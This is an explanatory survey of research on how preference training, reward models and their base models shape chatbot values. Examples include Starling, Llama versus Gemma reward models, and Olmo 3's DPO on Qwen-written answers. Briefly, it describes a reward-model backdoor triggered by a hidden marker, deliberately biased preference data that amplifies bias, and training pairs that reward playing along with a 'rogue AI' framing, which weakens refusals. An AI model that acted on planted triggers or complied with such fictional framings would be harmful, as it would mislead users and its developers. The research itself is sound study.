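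Ryan and colleagues tested only the first pair of reward model and policy. A later pair would have made a useful second case. Its reward model, described in Nexusflow's *Starling-RM-34B*, was trained on the same Nectar rankings but started from Yi-34B-Chat, made by the Chinese company 01.AI. According to Nexusflow's *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, the developers then used this reward model to train a new policy from a later version of OpenChat.

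### Survey answers that moved towards American opinion

Another result in the same paper seems to point the other way. Ryan and colleagues also measured how closely models agree with public opinion in the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia, using 245 poll questions from those countries. For example, 86% of respondents in Jordan called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 16% in the United States.

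For each question, the researchers compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than it matched people in three other countries, before and after Meta turned it into a chatbot.

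| Country compared with the United States | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

Llama 2's answers agreed slightly more with those of Nigerians than with those of Americans, while Llama 2 Chat's agreed more with those of Americans. Ryan and colleagues found the same reversal in all the models in their main comparison. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

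This does not contradict the Starling result, because the survey comparison covers all the training between the base model and the chatbot. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference training. Two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and 01.AI's Yi, showed a broadly similar pattern. 01.AI had used only supervised fine-tuning on Yi, and Yi still moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion, so supervised fine-tuning may be enough to cause such a shift.

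The paper's test of English dialects also suggests that most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Models read a conversation from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers, while preference training made far less difference.

Part of the survey shift may come from the multiple-choice format. A base model that handles such questions badly may spread its probability over the options in a way that resembles no particular country's answers. Learning the format alone could then make the model's answers closer to some countries' than to others'.

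### Reward models and demographic groups

While Ryan and colleagues compared one reward model with one nation's opinions, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in American surveys. The seven included Starling, Peking University's Beaver, and the UltraFeedback team's UltraRM. Yang had each model score the answer options to 493 Pew Research Center questions, one option at a time. He converted the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, then compared the probabilities with each group's answers. Yang also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people in many countries.

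Similarity varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, similarity to all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, with Starling at 0.893. A high figure need not mean shared opinions, because a reward model that scores every option almost equally produces a nearly flat distribution, which may be fairly close to the spread of answers in many groups.

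The order of the groups was more consistent from one reward model to another. On the Pew questions, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.67 over all groups, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. For citizenship the correlation averaged only 0.05, but there are just two groups, citizens and non-citizens, so any two models rank them in either the same order or the opposite order. Of the 21 pairs of models, 11 ranked them in the same order.

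The reward models differed more in how they scored stereotypes. Each item in the StereoSet test has a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. UltraRM tended to score the stereotyped sentence highest, while Beaver did not clearly favor any of the three.

Yang then tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding text before the question. The text was a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the person's background with its answer. The effects were statistically detectable but small, with effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064. Most models matched the target group better without the added text. A developer who borrows a reward model therefore cannot count on correcting its opinions with a prompt.

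Yang argues that only the order of the rewards matters in training, so two reward models with the same order would produce the same policy. That is true when picking the best of several answers, but not when training under a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. Starling is another problem for the argument, because its policy kept a different order from its reward model's. Yang did not train any policies and lists doing so as future work.

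### Following values through each stage of training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of controlled training that Ryan and colleagues could not. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tested them at intervals with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

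Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written largely by an older OpenAI model, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

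The contents of the datasets explain much of the difference. Among the examples on the 11 topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on a borrowed dataset had thus passed on the tendency of another company's model to refuse, although the dataset's makers had not set out to teach opinions.

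Preference training on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset changed less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods: DPO; PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They call the changes minimal. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but PPO raised support on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, so the description fits abortion better than climate change.

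Their explanation differs from that of Ryan and colleagues. Both datasets do contain prompts on these topics, but the two answers in a pair usually take a similar stance and differ in tone or length. If both answers favour immigration, for example, the model learns little from the pair about whether to favour it.

To test this, the researchers had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained once with the supporting answers labeled as chosen and once with the labels reversed. The table shows how much the average probability of the chosen stance on immigration changed for the smaller Llama model.

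| Fine-tuning data | Chosen stance | DPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | +0.53 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +0.46 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.28 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.26 | +0.37 | −0.02 |

Preference pairs can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal when the two answers in a pair disagree. On abortion, DPO moved the WildChat-tuned model toward the chosen stance by 0.84 when the chosen answers took one side and by 0.90 when they took the other.

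Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set by fine-tuning, and they attribute this to the KL penalty. Lowering β, the weight on that penalty, allowed more change, which supports their explanation. But their conclusion fits the WildChat-tuned model better than the Alpaca-tuned one. When they used PPO to train the Alpaca-tuned model towards opposition, its opposition rose by 0.16 to 0.54 on all 11 topics.

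One possible reason is that PPO can reward only answers that the policy writes itself, and a policy that nearly always answers neutrally gives the reward model few opposing answers to score. Before preference training, the Alpaca-tuned model must have opposed immigration with an average probability of at least 0.13, because DPO towards support lowered that probability by 0.13. The same training lowered it by only 0.02 for the WildChat-tuned model.

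*Value Drifts* supports the main Starling result, since it also found that ordinary preference training often leaves a model's opinions roughly unchanged. The two studies disagree about which earlier stage matters. Ryan and colleagues attribute the opinions to pretraining because Mistral and two differently fine-tuned versions of it ranked countries similarly, whereas *Value Drifts* reports large effects from fine-tuning. They may disagree because they measured opinions differently. Ryan and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how likely a model is to produce a fixed sentence, while *Value Drifts* classifies answers that the model writes. A model that has learned to refuse political questions will look neutral in its own answers even if its ranking of fixed sentences has hardly changed.

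Supervised fine-tuning also seems to account for much of the behaviour of some far larger models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the production versions on alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating in programming tasks, although the production versions had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which warns against extending it to other model families.

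These tests concern safety more than opinions about politics or countries. They also do not rule out that a reward model's preferences could influence a model through supervised fine-tuning. Developers sometimes use reward models to choose the answers for that stage, and Google DeepMind does not describe how it chose the answers in Gemini's fine-tuning mixture.

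## How a reward model's base model affects the values it rewards

A reward model starts as a language model, usually one that another company has pretrained and instruction-tuned. In two papers, a group based mainly at the University of Oxford studied how much this base model influences the reward model's scores. The group compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma and found that the two families ranked words such as "freedom" and "love" differently, even when trained on the same preference pairs.

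### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Most tests of reward models use answers picked in advance, so they find only the preferences that their makers thought to look for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which avoids this weakness. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

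Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's has about 256,000, including emoji, fragments of code and words in many languages. The method works only for very short answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

The team tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. Three came from one developer, known on Hugging Face as Ray2333. The researchers compared two of these in detail, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, both trained on the same preference data. On the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" ranked first, followed by "felicity" and other spellings of "love". On the Llama-based model, the top three were versions of "freedom". "LOVE" ranked fourth, only 0.11 points below first place, so the difference between the models is smaller than it appears from their top words alone.

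The lowest-scoring words differed more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and to words such as "murderers" and "Hitler", while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of code such as ".assertFalse". But "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score on the Llama-based model, and "blacks" was among the lowest on the Gemma-based one. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of preference datasets, so reward models learn to give the words themselves low scores.

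Two further results suggested that the base model influences a reward model's scores. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, as one would expect if a reward model kept some of its base model's estimates of which words are likely to come next. Reward models with the same base model also ranked tokens more alike. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar two rankings were, but it added little explanatory power once the regression also included leaderboard position. The regression cannot separate these influences well because it covers only ten models, which also differ in size, developer and training.

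### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The second paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), replaced the hand-picked contrast between "love" and "freedom" with lists of agency and communion words that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "capability", concern achieving one's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "friends" and "family", concern forming and keeping relationships.

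The first paper used three questions, about the greatest, the best and the worst thing ever. The second used 54. Half asked for the best thing, in wordings such as "the greatest thing in the world" or "the best thing of all time", and half for the worst. The negative questions help check whether a reward model simply scores a word highly whatever the question. If it rewards communion, communion words should rank high as the best thing and low as the worst.

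When ten reward models were asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The two families' averages differed clearly, by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43), but their rankings overlapped a great deal. If both sets of rankings followed a bell curve, a ranking drawn at random from the family with the stronger preference would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

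Both Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, which sorts words by moral concern, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher when asked for the best thing and lower when asked for the worst. But they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. That looks more like a bias toward certain vocabulary than a moral preference, so the agency and communion result is stronger evidence about values.

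The ten models come from only five developers, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the largest Llama-based one has 8 billion. The comparison alone therefore cannot show that the base model caused the difference. Christian and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in the base models, and then trained their own reward models.

### The reward implied by two language models

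If the preference came from the base models, it should be visible before any reward training. The team compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave, as answers, to 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the pattern again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, which is why the paper's title names pretraining as the source.

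A comparison of nouns from a list could still miss larger differences elsewhere in the vocabulary. To search all of it, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, of the kind that DPO uses. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the policy, it is

r(x, y) = β · log( Llama(y|x)/Gemma(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The formula gives the reward that would turn one model into another, provided both models give every answer a nonzero probability. It therefore applies to Gemma and Llama, even though Meta did not make Llama by training Gemma.

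Christian and colleagues write exp(β · r) instead of exp(r/β) in their formula for the best policy, so their β is 1 divided by the β used here, and a value of 20 in their formula corresponds to 0.05 here. But their formula for the implicit reward has β in front of the logarithm, which matches the convention used here. The order of the tokens is the same under either convention, and the score they finally use leaves β out.

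The raw implicit reward has a practical flaw. Most tokens are absurd answers with minute probabilities, and the ratio of two minute numbers can be enormous. The team therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the first model's probability for the token and q is the second's. For an invented example with β = 1, suppose two models divide nearly all their probability among three answers and give a tiny amount to a piece of code.

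| Answer | First model (p) | Second model (q) | Implicit reward, log(q/p) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Music | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| .setText | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.000003 |

The code fragment has by far the highest raw implicit reward for the second model, though neither model would ever give it as an answer. Weighting reduces the fragment's score to almost zero and leaves "Freedom" at the top of the ranking and "Love" at the bottom.

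To test the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the copy with the original using eight candidate scores. The weighted score was one of four that put all ten words in its top ten. It was also one of the two best when the researchers left out the chat formatting used in training. Of those two, they preferred the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

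A comparison of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B ranked "Freedom" first among their 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a pair of asterisks used for bold type. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Because "Freedom" ranked higher at every size, differences in size are unlikely to explain the ten reward models' preferences.

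Single tokens can still be misleading. Llama's favourites also included "Friend", "Har" and "Un", which may be the beginnings of the communion words "Friendship", "Harmony" and "Unity". But some of these fragments may rank high only because the two models divide words into tokens differently.

### Training reward models on identical data

Controlled training experiments give better evidence of causation. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and the same preference pairs for both. Some runs used version 0.2 of the Skywork data, about 77,000 pairs, most of which contain answers by Llama models. Others used samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a public collection of about 850,000 pairs. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of the model and ran the exhaustive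 search on it.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the first saved checkpoint and narrowed over the next three as each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap lasted until the end. Training on the preference data therefore made the two models more alike, but further training on the same pairs did not remove the remaining differences, which came from their base models.

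The amount of data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs to largely close the gap between Gemma and Llama, more than Skywork's published dataset and many others contain. Every run went through its data twice, so the runs with more pairs also trained for longer, and it is unclear whether the extra data or the longer training closed the gap.

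The estimate also does not carry over to other base models. Reward models that the team trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, seemed to widen. It remained after 106,000 pairs.

Training on far more data did not always remove the base model's influence. Ray2333's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on a mixture of about 632,000 preference pairs and then on the Skywork data. Their training method may be responsible, because it keeps the part of the base model that predicts words and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write. This could also preserve the base model's preferences. The "Love" and "Freedom" pair of models that started this line of research came from the same series, so it may have been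 an unusually strong case.

The team's training method may also have helped preserve the base model's influence. They used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Retraining all the weights might erase more of that influence, or erase it with fewer preference pairs.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of inheritance in reward models trained on full preference datasets. In *RewardBench 2*, they used reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu 3 (the Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 2) to score answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model's family slightly higher than the other groups did. The difference remained when the researchers compared reward models trained on the same data. This preference for a family's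 writing need not involve agency or communion, but it shows that inheritance also affects the scores of full-length answers.

### The policy's own base model

A finished chatbot has two base models behind it, one for the reward model and one for the policy. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the policy's base model. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3.

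The test used stories that call for tact. In one, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The policy is given the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight a policy gives to being informative, to being kind, and to appearing to care about one or the other.

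The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback pushed both the Qwen and Llama policies towards being informative, and HH-RLHF pushed them towards kindness, as expected from what each dataset rewards. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with every dataset and method tested, and the two did not converge. Training the Qwen policies with a reward model from Llama's family did not give them Llama's priorities.

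The results differed for one measure, which describes the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to be seen to have, from 0 for all kindness to 1 for all information. After DPO, Qwen scored close to 1 and Llama noticeably lower. After PPO, all four combinations of policy and dataset scored near 0.7. The shared reward model may have caused the scores to converge, but the experiment had no second reward model for comparison.

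Traces of the base model also survive instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across three repetitions, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. But Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning data changed political stances greatly and quickly, so the base model's influence seems to depend on the trait. Instruction data often contains views on immigration but rarely teaches directly how to treat an irrelevant number.

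### From word scores to a finished model

Christian and colleagues argue that the difference matters for finished models because a policy will learn to produce the highest-scoring tokens. They trained no policies, so their measurements do not establish this. Users seldom ask for the greatest thing ever in one word, and a reward model may score a paragraph about freedom quite differently from the word alone. In the 2025 paper, an automated search for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar themes, which is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond single words, but these answers were still phrases rather than normal replies.

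Even for one-word answers, the effect on the policy depends on β. The Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first scored it 0.11 points above "LOVE". Ideal training would raise the odds of "freedom" against "LOVE" by about 12% with β = 1, but would multiply them by about nine with β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used for PPO.

The spread of scores within each group matters too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out when reward training makes a type of answer more common. The type with the higher average reward gains under a strong KL penalty, but a few answers with exceptional scores can reverse the result under a weak one. Suppose that all communion answers score 2, while 90% of the starting model's agency answers score 1 and the other 10% score 6. Agency answers average only 1.5, so communion gains under a strong penalty (β = 5). Under a weak penalty (β = 1), agency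 gains because training greatly boosts the rare answers that score 6. The median ranks in Christian and colleagues' main analysis describe typical words, so they would be a poor guide to training under a weak penalty.

Experiments with planted preferences show that how strongly a reward model's preferences carry over to the policy varies. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, gave a reward model a preference for an odd pattern, such as a row of emoji, whenever a document in the prompt contained a hidden marker. On one dataset, the marker raised the reward for the pattern by 0.48 points. After reinforcement learning, it raised the pattern's log-probability in the policy by only about 0.08. On another dataset, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that the policy kept 17–23% of the signal. However, rewards and log-probabilities have different units, and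 how much a given reward difference changes log-probabilities depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty, so these percentages apply only to these runs.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. Reward models trained on a deliberately biased preference dataset were used to train unbiased versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO. Both language models became more biased, and the bias was amplified even when only 5% of the preference examples contained it. Both experiments introduced the preference through data and included prompts that elicited it. Training might not include prompts that elicit a preference inherited from a base model, which may have been the case with Starling's opinions about countries.

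How well the reward model matches the policy may also matter. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, an early version of Tülu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Good reward models that started from Tülu 3, and whose data matched the training prompts, raised this average to about 60. Those that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the reward model benchmark but raised the policy's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to create the mismatch. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

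If a developer uses a reward model from the same family as the policy, both will have the same inherited leanings. The reward would then tend to reinforce those leanings, and it would be hard to tell the reward model's influence from that of the policy's own base model. A reward model from another family brings in different leanings, but the policy may learn less from it.

Developers avoid these complications if they use a reward model only to pick the best of several answers, or to select data for later training, as Skywork did with ArmoRM. Malik and colleagues found that the mismatched Llama-based models picked answers well. Inherited preferences therefore reach a finished model most directly when developers use reward models as filters.

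Christian and colleagues have published their trained reward models, including pairs that differ only in whether they began as Llama or Gemma. Researchers could use these pairs for a fairly simple reinforcement learning experiment that is still missing. They could train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts, one with each reward model in a pair, then compare the advice the two copies give about work, family or friends.

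## Olmo 3: an American model tuned on answers written by Alibaba's Qwen

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. The institute pretrained the models itself, but much of its preference data consists of answers by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It published the preference pairs, the training code and a copy of the model from each stage, which makes Olmo 3 probably the best-documented case of an American model that depends on a Chinese one. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies how language models work internally, used these releases to predict how training on the pairs would change a model and to trace some unwanted behaviour to the pairs.

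### Preference pairs without a judge

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of finished model: Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both kinds go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

For earlier models, the institute used a judge to make preference pairs, as the UltraFeedback team did. That works best when the answers come from a varied pool of models, but few open models in 2025 wrote out their reasoning. For the Think models, the team therefore used delta learning, named after the difference between two answers. Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answer to each prompt, and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about 50 times smaller, writes the rejected one. Nobody compares the two answers, because the method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which is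 usually but not always true.

Hugging Face had already paired the same two Qwen models to train the reasoning mode of SmolLM3, a small model it released in mid-2025.

The method doesn't need a strong model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an experiment on Tülu 3 8B in which small models wrote all the answers. Pairs with chosen answers by Qwen2.5 3B worked as well as the institute's original Tülu 3 data, whose chosen answers were far better, and raised the average score by 0.4 points more. Answers by Llama 3.2 3B also raised Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 5.5 points, although that Llama model was worse at the test than Tülu. If either family works, benchmark scores give a developer little reason to ask how the two families' values differ.

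### Why contrast helped where imitation did not

Ettinger and colleagues compared two ways of training a development version of the 7B Think model on Qwen's answers. In one, they trained the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, and in the other, they used DPO to train it to prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
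|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before either method | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Olmo after imitation | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training Olmo to imitate the Qwen3 answers lowered all ten of its scores. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these answers were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from, even though Qwen3 32B beat this version of Olmo on every benchmark. The team had checked many of the earlier examples for correctness, for instance by running code against tests, but it describes no such check on the Qwen3 answers. Imitation also makes a model more likely to reproduce everything in an answer, including its mistakes.

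DPO instead trains Olmo on the difference between the two answers in a pair. If both Qwen models make the same mistake, the pair does little to teach it to Olmo, but a mistake that only the small model makes becomes less likely. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, and three of the ten scores fell slightly. DPO also helped the next stage, reinforcement learning, which in single runs brought the average to 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 directly after fine-tuning.

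### Who wrote the data

The Think preference set has 200,000 prompts, and Qwen wrote both answers to each. WildChat supplied 40,701 of the prompts. Another 32,778, about 16%, came from UltraFeedback, but the set doesn't use that dataset's GPT-4 scores. About 12,000 prompts came from safety datasets.

The Instruct set is more mixed. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Goodfire's audit, reports 259,922 pairs. About 125,000 use delta learning. For another 125,000, a GPT model judged answers from a wider pool of models, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. The later update, Olmo 3.1, kept these recipes. Its Think model just had more reinforcement learning, and its 32B Instruct model used the same preference data.

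Qwen's role in the Think models extends well beyond preference training. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, generated about three-quarters of the 2.3 million fine-tuning examples for the 7B model. DeepSeek R1, also Chinese, generated the answers to the chat and safety prompts. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scored ordinary conversation by default, and the institute trained without a KL penalty that might have limited how far the policy shifted toward responses that Qwen3 scored highly.

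Ettinger and colleagues did screen for one kind of inherited value, removing fine-tuning examples whose reasoning contained many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". For the Think preference pairs, they mention only two filters of this sort, one for unsuitable topics and one for answers in which a model identifies itself as something other than Olmo. They applied both filters only to the chosen answers.

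### What can pass from Qwen to Olmo

When the same model always wins, one can work out what DPO is aiming at. Suppose that each pair has one answer from the strong model and one from the weak model, drawn independently. Someone who sees two answers, y and z, without knowing which model wrote which, should put the odds that y is the chosen one at

strong(y|x) · weak(z|x) to strong(z|x) · weak(y|x)

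The Bradley–Terry model gives exactly these odds if the reward is

r(x, y) = log( strong(y|x)/weak(y|x) )

This is the same sort of reward that Christian and colleagues calculated from Gemma and Llama. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

policy(y|x) ∝ start(y|x) · ( strong(y|x)/weak(y|x) )^(1/β)

So the policy moves towards whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one, whether or not it is an improvement. Traits that both models show equally cancel out.

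In an invented example, Qwen3 32B avoids a sensitive question 90% of the time, and Olmo avoids it 10% of the time before DPO. With β = 1, how often Olmo avoids it after DPO depends entirely on how often the small Qwen model does.

| How often Qwen3 0.6B avoids the question | How often Olmo avoids it after ideal DPO |
|---|---|
| 40% | 60% |
| 85% | 15% |
| 95% | 5% |

In the last row, Olmo becomes more willing to answer, although both Qwen models nearly always avoid the question. If Olmo had imitated Qwen3 32B perfectly, it would instead have reached 90% in every row.

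Delta learning should therefore pass on fewer of the traits the Qwen models share than fine-tuning on Qwen's answers does. If Alibaba trained both the larger and smaller models to treat a political subject the same way, that treatment should mostly cancel out, but if only the larger model learned it well, Olmo would move towards it. Anyone can check which is the case by asking both Qwen models the same questions, without training anything.

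Real training only approximates the formula. The formula also doesn't cover the half of the Instruct data judged by GPT, where the judge's preferences matter too. Qwen's values would more likely have reached the Think models through fine-tuning, because that stage trained them to imitate a Qwen model on well over a million examples.

### Predicting the effects before training

Reading 260,000 pairs by hand is impractical, so Goodfire's method searches them automatically, without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a refusal or a web link.

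Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the institute's data and stopped before preference training. They ran every Instruct pair through this model and recorded which features were active in each answer. Then they put related features into groups and gave each pair a score for each group:

score = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the group

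If a group for refusals has ten features, with one active only in the chosen answer and three active only in the rejected answer, the pair scores −0.2.

They also sorted the pairs into 512 subjects by the content of both answers, ignoring which one was chosen so that the analysis wouldn't be circular. Finally, they compared the average score within each subject with the average over all other pairs, which removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. If the result for refusals in stories about crime were clearly negative, they would predict that DPO will make the model refuse requests for such stories less often.

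A second version of the method starts by selecting pairs with one kind of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, then looks for features that differ unusually between the chosen and rejected answers.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. Predictions from the first version accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9), and those from the second for 58%. The second version covers rarer cases, since one kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. In both tests, the researchers measured the changes with the same features they had used to predict them. The prompts also came from the training data, so the method might do less well on unfamiliar ones.

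A separate study of Olmo is consistent with this. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the dataset alone to predict how DPO would change the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. They also found that safety-related values became stronger during fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

### Fewer refusals of harmful requests

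Goodfire's analysis also indicated that DPO would weaken refusals. In many of the pairs responsible, the user presents a harmful request as fiction. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user invents a world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer who sells a certain substance. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses.

Bhalla and colleagues then measured the effect on four models. For the two Olmo models, they started from the institute's fine-tuned versions and repeated its DPO training. Tülu 3 70B was trained on its own, older preference data. In the table, the harmless requests are worded to look like attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and general ability is the average score on 17 tests.

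| Model | Harmful answers, before → after DPO | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 10.4% → 2.0% | 54.1 → 62.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 10.0% → 0.0% | 58.8 → 69.8 |
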